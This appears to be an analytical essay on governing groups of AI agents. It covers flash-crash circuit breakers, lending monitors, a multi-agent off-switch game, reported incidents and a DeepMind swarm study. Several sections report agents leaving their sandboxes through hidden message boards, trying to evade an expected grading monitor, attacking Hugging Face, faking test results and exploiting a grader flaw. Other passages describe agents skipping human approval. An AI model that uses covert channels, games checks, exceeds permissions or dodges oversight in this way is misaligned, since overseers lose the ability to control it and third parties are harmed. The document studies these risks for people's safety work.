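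By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders on the exchange covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the exchange, recorded a fall of 12.75 index points in about half a second after several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts.

At that moment the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, as it was set to do when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than six points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set the reopening price. Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the fall.

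The selling program was legal, and most of the other traders seem to have done nothing unusual. Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before, and found that the most active fast traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the earlier days. But these firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, which was enough for an ordinary afternoon but far too few to absorb the 75,000 that the program was selling.

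US authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, an illegal practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. How much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed, and the joint report explains the crash without them.

The timing suggests that the pause helped, though this was only one event. Shares offer a rough comparison, because they trade on many exchanges and had no common pause of this kind. Some kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June the SEC approved a rule that halts trading in a covered stock for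 five minutes, on every US market at once, if its price moves 10 percent within five minutes.

### Lenders that pass every check

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, a September 2026 paper from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, deals with a harm that is harder to notice than a crash because it can build up while every check passes.

A small example shows how. Two groups of 100 people apply for loans. They are equally creditworthy, and each group has one applicant at every score from 1 to 100. People in the first group have long credit histories, so their scores are accurate to within 5 points. People in the second have short histories, and their scores are accurate only to within 15. A lending agent sensibly deducts something for uncertainty. Leaving out random noise, the paper's rule is to approve an applicant when

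$$\mu - \lambda s \geq \tau$$

where *μ* is the score, *s* is the uncertainty, *λ* is how cautious the agent is and *τ* is the pass mark, here 60.

| Caution (*λ*) | Approved, long history | Approved, short history | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 33 | 5 |
| 1 | 36 | 26 | 10 |
| 2 | 31 | 11 | 20 |

The local check in the paper tests whether two applicants with the same adjusted score get the same decision, and they always do. If the bank also requires approval rates to differ by no more than 5 points, an agent with a caution of 1 breaks that rule but still passes every local check.

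This proves the paper's point that passing local checks doesn't guarantee an acceptable total. But a single lender would have the same problem, so the example is less about groups of agents than it seems. An auditor would find the problem by comparing that lender's approval rates for the two groups. The paper describes its case as one of shared signals and unequal measurement, and doesn't offer it as a general proof about agents that interact strategically.

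In another example, both lenders would pass even the stricter audit. Agent A approves 60 percent of its applicants from either group, and agent B approves 20 percent from either group. A third agent distributes applications from 100 people with long histories and 100 with short ones. Because A's forms ask for five years of records, it sends A 80 people from the first group and 20 from the second, and sends the rest to B. A and B together then approve 52 people from the first group and 28 from the second. Neither lender treats the groups differently, so nobody could find the 24-point gap by examining A or B alone.

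In the paper's simulation, 200 lending agents assess two equally creditworthy groups over 400 steps. The gap in approval rates grows from 5 to 41 percentage points, though no agent ever fails its local check. However, the simulation makes each agent more cautious by a small random amount at each step, so the growth is largely built in. The agents' decisions shift together because they all respond to the same figures for losses on past loans, much as copies of one model can make the same mistake.

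When the researchers added a monitor for the whole population, the gap stayed at 5.2 points. The monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents whenever the gap passed 5 points, and applied a correction in proportion to the excess. The paper expects a monitor like this to help if mediation is complete and three other conditions hold:

1. The collective rule can be written as a statistic with a threshold.
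2. The monitor measures that statistic accurately and quickly enough to leave time before serious harm.
3. The system can reduce the agents' authority within that time.

The paper calls this a hypothesis and hasn't tested it on working lenders. The simulated monitor reads the gap directly, so its success mostly shows that the idea is coherent. The simulated agents are also simple formulas rather than language models. The paper proposes field trials that would measure, among other things, how often such a monitor wrongly restrains agents and what that costs the business.

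A second simulation tests whether a monitor can give early warning of a violation. One monitor counts forbidden actions, while another compares the overall mix of decisions with the mix the bank expected. The monitor that compares the mix raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the one that counts forbidden actions. But the simulation was designed so that the drift began among permitted decisions, where only the first of these could detect it. That monitor would also miss a harm that left the overall mix unchanged.

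Approval rates are not the only property that can hold for each agent but fail for the whole system. Sellers' agents can end up charging high prices together, which one experiment tried to prevent with a "governance graph". Harmful work can also be split into parts that each look harmless, so that every agent has valid permission for its own part.

### Agents that would each accept being switched off

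An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. If every group of corrigible agents were also corrigible, a designer could test agents one at a time and trust any group of them to stop when told.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a single agent. Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete a company's old files. It estimates that deletion is equally likely to be worth 10, because storage costs money, or −6, because somebody still needs the files. Deleting without asking is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it asks a manager who knows the true value, she allows the deletion only when it is worth 10, so asking is worth 5 on average. An agent that aims to do what the manager wants, but is unsure what that is, therefore does best by asking.

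Managers also make mistakes, and Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out how much that matters. In their model the manager approves an action worth *u* with probability

$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}$$

where a larger *β* means more mistakes. With *β* = 1, she approves an action worth 1 about 73 percent of the time and an action worth 3 about 95 percent of the time. If the agent's belief about the value is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it waits for approval exactly when

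$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An agent with a standard deviation of 2 asks this manager when the mean is between −2 and 2. Above 2 it is confident enough to go ahead, and below −2 it switches itself off.

In the version with several agents, all of them choose at the same time whether to act, wait or switch off. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. They call the group corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium (no agent could do better by changing only its own choice) and there is no equilibrium in which some agent would do worse by waiting.

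They illustrate the difference with two rival countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. These are the payoffs to one country's system:

| | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system does best by waiting when the other is off, so each is individually corrigible. Waiting is also best when the other waits, but when the other acts, acting scores 3 and waiting scores 2. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both act, and the second is enough to make the pair incorrigible by definition.

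This doesn't mean that they will act. With these payoffs, a system should act rather than wait only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. That is a high level of suspicion, though not an absurd one in a crisis.

Agrawal and colleagues say this example isn't a direct case of their theory, which mostly concerns two agents that receive the same payoff. In the theory, whether the pair is corrigible depends on how the values of the two agents' actions combine. If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, the pair is corrigible exactly when each agent is. Agrawal and colleagues call this result "knife-edge" because it fails for several other ways of combining the values.

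The threshold formula explains why. Suppose one agent can move a company's customer records to a new system and another can move its invoices. Each thinks its own move is worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the manager has a *β* of 1. Either agent alone would ask first, since 1 is below the threshold of 2. But if both moves go ahead, the company can close the old system, which is worth an extra 2. An agent that expects the other to go ahead thinks its own move will add 3, which is above the threshold, so it doesn't ask. The other agent reasons the same way, so both going ahead is an equilibrium.

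The agents share the manager's goal and aren't competing. They act without asking because the manager might wrongly refuse, and a wrong refusal now does more harm. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than acting, however the values combined.

These results apply to idealised agents that calculate expected payoffs, know one another's beliefs and can't talk before they choose. The proofs consider only equilibria in which no agent picks at random. The results don't show how often language-model agents would skip approval. If the two countries' systems could talk and trust each other, both would prefer to wait.

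The model also lets the agents act without approval, which complete mediation is meant to prevent. If the company's old system refuses every transfer that the manager hasn't approved, the agents' preferences don't matter. This is an advantage of architecture over relying on the agents' good character. Such a safeguard is easier to arrange inside one company than between two rival countries.

### Building the limit into the protocol

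Supporters of decentralised systems have a good reply to all these cases: a protocol can check the total as well as the parts. Congestion control and Bitcoin already do this without a central observer. Lost packets reflect everyone's combined traffic, and the difficulty of mining adjusts to how fast the whole network finds blocks.

Both had a limit that was easy to enforce. Any participant can detect the total, or at least its effects. Nobody has to choose a link's capacity each day, and few people have reason to argue about Bitcoin's ten minutes between blocks. For most other collective limits, someone has to see the total, choose the threshold and act in time.

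The exchange could see the total in 2010 because the E-mini trades in only one place. Shares in a single company trade in many places, so the rule for shares had to come from the SEC. Lending is even harder to monitor because, outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race. A lender therefore often lacks the data to work out whether its own approvals are fair, let alone those of the whole market.

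Even with perfect data, a monitor needs time to distinguish discrimination from chance. Suppose lenders approve 35 percent of applicants from each of two groups, without discriminating. Among 100 applicants from each group, the approval rates will differ by 5 points or more about half the time by chance. Among 2,000 from each group, this happens about once in a thousand times. A monitor that acts on such a gap after 100 applicants will often restrain agents that have done nothing wrong. Waiting for 2,000 avoids most of these mistakes, but a real problem may affect many people in the meantime.

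An agent can also meet a threshold in more than one way. In the first lending example, an agent with a caution of 1 approved 36 people with long histories and 26 with short ones. It could close the gap by approving ten more people with short histories or by refusing ten of the 36 with long histories. Both bring the statistic to zero, but the first exposes the bank to some extra risk and the second denies ten people loans, so someone has to decide which outcome the rule is meant to produce.

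The exchange's pause avoided most of these difficulties. The exchange can read a price instantly, and five seconds without trading does little damage if the alarm is false. Nobody had to act at 2:45, but the exchange had chosen the six points and the five seconds beforehand and could change them. It now also has a broader mechanism, described in CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, which can briefly suspend a group of related futures when the leading one triggers it. CFTC rules let exchanges comply by adopting controls "reasonably designed" to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions, and require them to report significant disruptions.

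A protocol can enforce a collective limit faster than any committee could, but in this case a central body is still responsible for the limit, and a regulator oversees that body. The two countries with the undersea cables have no exchange between them. They could build a similar pause into their systems, but they would first have to agree on what triggers it and who can end it.

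## What happens when agents act outside the architecture?

The exchange could pause E-mini trading for five seconds in 2010 because every E-mini trade went through its computers. During the pause, traders could still have phoned one another to agree on what to do next, and a trader who disliked pauses could have moved to a market without them. In any architecture, agents may similarly find a way to affect one another that the designers didn't intend, or leave for a system with looser rules. Either way, the system loses complete mediation, because it no longer checks every relevant action.

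Unintended channels are an old problem in computing. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson pointed out that a program forbidden to send messages can still signal through anything it shares with another program, for instance by locking and unlocking a file that both use. Prisoners do much the same when they tap on a water pipe that connects their cells.

### The agents that were supposed to be alone

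In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must build a working attack on a program with a known weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or contact one another, and their instructions allowed them to use only the weakness named in the task. But they shared one service, for installing software packages.

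About 1,200 of the agents used that service to leave messages for one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also ran code in Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day.

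Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 pairs, and the sandboxes were meant to keep every pair apart. One shared service connected them all.

Most of the agents that used the message board seem to have been stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. OpenAI found that these 22 percent accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent that could not solve its task could either fail or look for another way to pass.

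An agent passes by submitting a "flag", a piece of secret data meant to prove that it got into the program. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without getting in. METR believes that submitting them would have earned full marks. OpenAI hadn't built a check on how flags were obtained, but the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected one, in which a model would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way.

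The agents didn't cheat in the easy way because they expected a penalty, though none existed. A breach isn't worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *g*, and the agents assumed that *p*, the chance of being caught, was high, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to lower it. They attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, hoping to find clues there about how the scoring worked.

### How the attack spread

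The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when one agent asked for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some agents became coordinators, though nobody had appointed them. One of these sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR could trace work by 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents back to that coordinator.

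Some agents also risked their own tasks for the group. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably make them fail. This is a problem for any architecture that relies on making breaches unprofitable. An agent that will fail anyway has nothing to lose, so *L* is zero, and the others get whatever it learns.

On 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and other agents soon reproduced it. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out.

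The 90 percent figure probably overstates how strongly agents are influenced by each other's example, because these agents had already spent hours cheating together. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent of the agents launched used the board. METR studied only those that did, so its data can't show how many others noticed the board and ignored it.

It is also hard to tell whether the agents were copying each other or following instructions. The board carried requests and assignments, and OpenAI had trained the main model involved to work with other agents. OpenAI later reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that unauthorised communication hadn't become more common overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply.

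### Who noticed?

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had received several warnings by then.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None described in its report |
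| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test and its message board | On-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brings down the shared service, and staff find that someone has taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the service, which erases the board, and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents start new message boards | None |
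| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether it has lost any data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the connection with Hugging Face | OpenAI stops the test and informs Hugging Face |

The staff who answered the June alert knew about the message board, but OpenAI says its existence and importance weren't apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Hayek objected to central planning because knowledge stays with the people on the spot, as evidently happened at OpenAI.

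Accounts differ on how much OpenAI had switched off. Anderson writes that it intentionally disabled monitoring systems for these tests. OpenAI says it turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the models' full abilities, and that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research. The security alerts still worked. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the reasoning monitor it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, people who received an alert in June let the test continue.

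Reconstructing the attack afterwards was difficult too. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them far too long for them to read. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Agents had faked results in at least 96 of the records. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which appears to conflict with METR's finding unless the two are describing different records.

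### The German wiki

A similar incident had happened in mid-June. In *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark quotes the researchers who discovered it. The agents had to look things up on the web and were supposed to be able to read pages but not write on them. They found a way to write anyway and left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki.

The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident and says it is working out when and how to tell the public about such cases.

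The agents in the wiki case had an ordinary research task, which makes it harder to blame everything on one badly chosen service or on the nature of hacking tests. Other companies' agents have done similar things. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

### Did the architecture fail, or the company?

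The incidents are strong evidence against relying on built-in barriers alone. OpenAI had designed the sandboxes to isolate the agents and evidently thought they did, but the agents could still change something that other agents could read. Supporters of architecture can correctly reply that complete mediation was therefore never in place. But designers can check only the routes they have thought of, and these agents found weaknesses that nobody had known about.

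The risk grows with the number of agents. Suppose a single agent gets past a barrier only one time in a thousand. If a thousand agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent, and with ten thousand it is practically certain. Once the agents have a message board, an agent that gets through can tell all the others how. Closing every channel may be hopeless, which is why some researchers would rather give agents an open channel that people can audit.

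But the incidents provide much less evidence about decentralised governance. One company launched the agents, wrote their instructions, owned the computers and could stop the tests. The agents had no deposits to lose and no protocol for punishing one another. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger compares the Hugging Face test to removing prisoners' handcuffs to see what they do. The comparison is fair, although the test environment was supposed to contain the agents even without such restraints.

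If anything, the incidents show a central controller failing. OpenAI had the authority to stop the tests on 27 June but didn't. Hugging Face, an outsider, caught the attack, which supports the view that a system is safer when several independent parties watch it.

Central control worked much better once OpenAI understood what was happening. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down. On 29 July, nine days after stopping the test, it found one more version still running and shut that down too. The search took this long even though OpenAI owned every copy. If the model had been openly published, copies could have been on strangers' computers, and nobody would have had the authority to stop them.

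### Tornado Cash

An agent that leaves for another system poses a different problem, because the rules of the system it left may be working perfectly. A bank can check every payment its customers make through it, but not the payments they make elsewhere. The best-documented case is Tornado Cash, the payment-hiding program that Hu and Rong cite, although it isn't an AI system.

Users pay a fixed amount, such as one ether, into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address. If a hundred people have paid in, an observer of the blockchain can't tell which of them is making a given withdrawal. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the pools.

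In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, because North Korean hackers, among others, had used it to launder stolen money. The code-hosting site GitHub took down Tornado Cash's code, and Circle, a company that issues digital dollars, froze those held at the sanctioned addresses. The fall in transactions that Hu and Rong point to happened because companies like these complied, but the pools themselves kept working.

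Prosecutors also charged the program's developers, but this did not change its code. After Pertsev was sentenced in the Netherlands, a New York jury in August 2025 convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by imposing the sanctions, because the law allowed it to block property, and code that nobody can own or change isn't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Going into 2026, two of the people who wrote the program were contesting their convictions.

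The sanctions had worked, as far as they did, where money moved between Tornado Cash and the ordinary economy. Most people who hide money want to spend it eventually, which usually requires an exchange or another company that has to obey the law. An agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on rented computing power needs to move money into the ordinary economy much less often.

### Who leaves?

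An agent that moves to a laxer system may lose most of its customers. Suppose a translating agent earns 400 dollars a week in a strict marketplace and spends 100 of it on checks and deposits, which leaves 300. A lax marketplace charges nothing but has a tenth of the customers, so the agent would earn 40 dollars there. An honest translator stays because it makes more in the strict marketplace, but a fraudulent one that can't pass the checks earns nothing there, so it moves for any gain.

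When fraudsters leave a marketplace with strict rules, its customers benefit. But their departure also makes the rules look more effective than they are, because the marketplace's record improves even if the fraudsters go on to cheat just as many people elsewhere.

Hu and Rong call this "enforcement migration" and consider it one of the two main risks of governing by protocol. But they think it is manageable because the builders of the underlying systems are fewer and easier to find than the agents' owners. An authority could deal with the makers of the blockchains and of the secure chips on which agents run, instead of chasing an anonymous agent from one blockchain to the next.

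The argument is much stronger for chips than for blockchains. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and nobody can copy a chip factory quickly. Blockchain software is mostly public, so anyone can copy it and remove a rule. Ethereum Classic exists because a minority kept running the old rules.

The number of builders matters because agents need only one lax system to move to. If each builder independently has a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 81 percent with four builders and 36 percent with twenty. A single noncompliant builder may not attract many honest agents, for the same reason that the translator stayed, but the agents that most need watching could still move to its system.

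An authority also has to reach the builders while they can still change the system. Tornado Cash had only a few developers, who were easy to find, but by the time prosecutors charged them they could no longer change the pools. Hu and Rong's incapacitation gap, in which the responsible person can't alter the running system, therefore applies to builders as well as to the owners of agents. To ensure that a blockchain includes a rule against unidentified agents, an authority has to approve the design before launch, or at least threaten to punish anyone who launches without the rule.

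The body that enforces the design rule is a central controller again, although its members are builders rather than agents. It has to decide who counts as a builder, judge whether a design satisfies the rule, stop designs that don't, and change the rule when it turns out to be bad. Hu and Rong accept this, but it means their answer to migration can't support the claim that architecture removes the need for central authority.

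The authority would also need to reach builders in other countries. Hu and Rong mention that Bitcoin mining moved abroad after China banned it in 2021. Large miners were easier to find than most software developers because they ran warehouses full of machines that used a lot of electricity. The ban drove many of them out of China, but they moved their machines to places such as Kazakhstan and Texas, and the Bitcoin network kept running.

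## Can agents police one another?

Even where no authority can reach the agents or the people who built their systems, the agents may be able to enforce the rules themselves by refusing to deal with cheats. This works only if cheats would lose enough by being excluded.

### What a cheat stands to lose

Suppose an agent in good standing earns *v* in every round from dealing with its peers. By cheating it gains *g* once. With probability *d* the others find out and never deal with it again. A round later counts for only a fraction *δ* as much as the present one, for instance because the agent may have shut down by then. Exclusion therefore costs it *δv* in the next round, *δ*²*v* in the one after, and so on, which adds up to *δv*/(1 − *δ*). The agent complies if

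$$g \leq \frac{d\,\delta v}{1-\delta}$$

This is the earlier comparison of *g* with *p* × *L*, with the loss worked out. If *g* = 10, *v* = 2 and *δ* = 0.9, the agent has a 90 percent chance of surviving from each round to the next and can expect an average of nine more rounds, worth 2 each.

| Situation | Expected loss | Does a gain of 10 pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Peers always find out | 18 | No |
| Peers find out half the time | 9 | Yes |
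| Peers always find out, but a new identity restores half of the lost standing | 9 | Yes |

In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the game theory, Wolitzky (2022) points out that when everyone sees everything, the condition is the same for ten agents as for ten million. Size matters because it makes cheats harder to spot. If the group can check only ten agents per round, each agent's chance of being checked falls as the group grows. In this example *d* must be at least 10/18, so ten checks per round can deter cheating in a group of at most 18 agents.

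New identities also limit how well agents can police one another, because a cheat can return under a new one and be no worse off than any other newcomer. A marketplace can respond by treating newcomers badly. Here they would have to work unpaid for eight rounds before a new identity stopped being worth taking, and nobody could trust them with anything worth stealing during that time. Honest newcomers would face the same treatment and lose 57 percent of what they could otherwise expect to earn.

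Somebody also has to report the cheat. Wolitzky describes evidence that in 2006 and 2007, eBay sellers retaliated against buyers who gave them bad ratings by rating them badly in return, which made buyers reluctant to complain. In 2008 eBay itself, rather than its traders, changed the rules to stop sellers from doing this, which probably made the ratings more honest.

### Punishment among strangers

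Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that cooperation can survive in a large population even if agents rarely meet the same partner twice and do not recognise one when they do. In Kandori's scheme, every agent cooperates until someone cheats it, then cheats everyone it meets, and its victims do the same. At first the number of cheats roughly doubles each round, so cheating can spread to most of a thousand agents in little more than ten rounds, and to most of a million in about twice that time. Eventually the original cheat meets hardly anyone who still cooperates, so an agent that cares enough about the future does better not to start cheating.

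This is an odd way to keep order, because it punishes every agent for what one did. Later versions limit the damage by occasionally starting over, so they can tolerate a few accidental breaches. But a large open system is likely to contain some agents that always cheat, and these versions can't cope with them.

Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved in 2020 that cooperation among anonymous agents collapses as the population grows, however patient the agents are, if each has some chance of being a constant cheat. Suppose there are 10,000 agents and each has a 1 percent chance of being a constant cheat. About 100 will be, give or take ten. If an honest agent starts cheating too, one more cheat makes almost no difference to how the rest behave. The agent therefore loses practically nothing by cheating, and every other honest agent is in the same position.

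Agents that meet often benefit from recognising one another, because each pair can play something like Tit for Tat. In a large population, most pairs meet too rarely for that. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore associate exclusion with small groups whose members can see what the others do, and contagion with large groups whose members know less about one another's past.

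Gossip can make a large group more like a small one. If agents tell each partner what they know about everyone else's standing, agents hear about a cheat long before they meet it. Wolitzky reports that this restores cooperation under fairly mild conditions, even when some agents always cheat.

But the gossip has to be true, or the agents have to notice when it isn't. Posting a false rating on Ethereum's reputation registry costs a few cents at most. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether agents notice lies. One agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could work out which scout was lying by comparing them. As that rate rose, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5, a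 stronger model, stayed near 85 percent.

Agents can also be too sceptical. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that pointed to the right one was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with between 17 and 36 percent for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An honest agent that has seen another agent cheat similarly knows something the rest of the group doesn't, and may have as much trouble getting the group to act on it.

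### Ostrom's eight principles

People have nevertheless governed themselves for long periods without a ruler making every decision. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how they share resources such as forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, which anyone can ruin by taking too much. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), the published version of her Nobel lecture, reports that simply letting people talk to each other reduced overuse in experiments, which game theory hadn't predicted. Large studies of Nepalese irrigation systems and of forests in many countries also cast doubt on the idea that governments always manage such resources better than the people who use them.

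Ostrom's 1990 book drew eight principles from arrangements that had lasted. The first four below are based on a summary of *Beyond Markets and States*, and the last four on a table titled *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*.

1. It is clear who may use the resource.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. The users have a say in changing the rules.
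4. Insiders who answer to the users do the monitoring.
5. Sanctions depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. *Outside governments don't challenge the users' right to organise.*
8. *If the resource is part of a larger system, the work of governing it is spread over several layers, one inside another.*

The two principles in italics presuppose authorities beyond the group. A fishing village can enforce its own rules partly because a government that could overrule it chooses not to. An irrigation group that controls one branch of a canal still needs some arrangement with the people upstream. The first principle also assumes that the group can tell its members apart, which an open system for agents can't do if fake identities are easy to create. Ostrom's evidence therefore strongly supports the weak claim, that a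 central controller can leave a great deal to the users, but it gives little support to the strong one, because these groups governed themselves inside a larger political order.

The fifth principle is also hard to reconcile with the deterrence condition, which favours the harshest punishment available, because real peers make mistakes. If an honest agent has a 2 percent chance of being wrongly convicted in each round, and conviction means permanent expulsion, it has only a 36 percent chance of still being a member after fifty rounds. Milder penalties do less harm to the innocent but also deter less. In the running example, a cheat excluded for three rounds loses about 5, so it still comes out ahead after a first offence that gains it 10. Graduated sanctions suit small, often repeated breaches, such as a farmer taking water out of turn, much better than they suit a single breach that can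 empty an account.

Peer pressure seems to depend on social ties too. Wolitzky cites Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty's study of school committees in western Kenya. Committees in ethnically diverse areas put less pressure on parents who were behind with school fees, and their schools had less money. Miguel and Gugerty argue that this is because people can sanction members of their own group, with whom they share friends and favours, but not outsiders. Unless somebody designs such ties, agents that belong to unrelated companies may have none.

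### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

In September 2026 Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in which AI agents tried to police one another without being told to. The researchers had set out to see how a large group of agents collaborates. Clark and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* both describe the study in some detail.

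The researchers asked 100 agents, all running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, some simple and others still unsolved. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that allows a program to check every step. They could post on a public board, send one another private messages, and read a shared library to which the system added every proof the grading program accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any agent that tried it would be detected and get no credit, but only the grading program enforced this.

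In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 of the problems legitimately. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the grading program that let it pass off unproved conjectures as proved. Its false proofs went into the library, where other agents looking for good techniques learned the trick. Within 27 minutes, the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
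|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Dismissed the rules and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it too |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs until no problems were left |

The converts' reasons closely fit the deterrence condition. They saw false proofs enter the library without penalty, and one wrote that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", which meant it had decided that *d* was close to zero. Good standing was also worth very little, because each problem closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted proof. An honest agent could put a lot of work into a problem and get nothing because a cheat had submitted first. The problems were also running out, so there would soon be no later rounds in which to benefit from good standing, and one convert urged itself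 to cheat faster.

The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14 and tried several tactics. An agent called prover-beta audited the library, worked out what had happened and wrote to three other agents. It also filed reports demanding disqualifications, and announced in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored the integrity of the contest. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw was real without using it in a submission, warned everyone on the public board, and quit. Several whistleblowers and some of the cheats proposed repairs to the grading program.

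None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. They sent complaints to an address they thought belonged to the organisers, but nobody read them until the run was over. Refusing to deal with the cheats did not help either, and Prover-beta's boycott only removed one honest competitor. In Kandori's model a cheat suffers because it needs partners, but these cheats needed nothing from the agents they were beating.

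A Byzantine vote among 100 agents can tolerate up to 33 dishonest ones, and only 14 were dishonest here. If every proof had needed approval from 67 agents, those 14 couldn't have passed one on their own. For the vote to work, though, the 62 agents that noticed nothing would have had to inspect the proofs themselves instead of trusting the grading program, as they evidently did.

The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it probably wasn't a fluke, though the share of agents that object may not be a quarter every time. One whistleblower guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to test whether agents would cheat. An agent that thinks it is being tested may be more likely to report others than it would be at work.

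### Would open channels and sanctions have helped?

DeepMind's researchers draw on Ostrom for their remedies. The Indian Express quotes them as recommending graduated sanctions and rules that the agents choose collectively. They also want designers to give agents communication channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored". They argue that agents without a legitimate channel build a hidden one, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki and before the attack on Hugging Face. In an open channel, people and other agents can at least see what is happening. The whistleblowers found the fraud because the false proofs were in a public library.

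The study didn't test these remedies, and its evidence about open channels is mixed. The library exposed the trick, but other agents also learned the trick from it. Without the library, the cheating might have stayed with prover-theta for much longer. Open channels also need someone to monitor them. The agents already had a way to complain, but it failed because nobody was monitoring the complaints.

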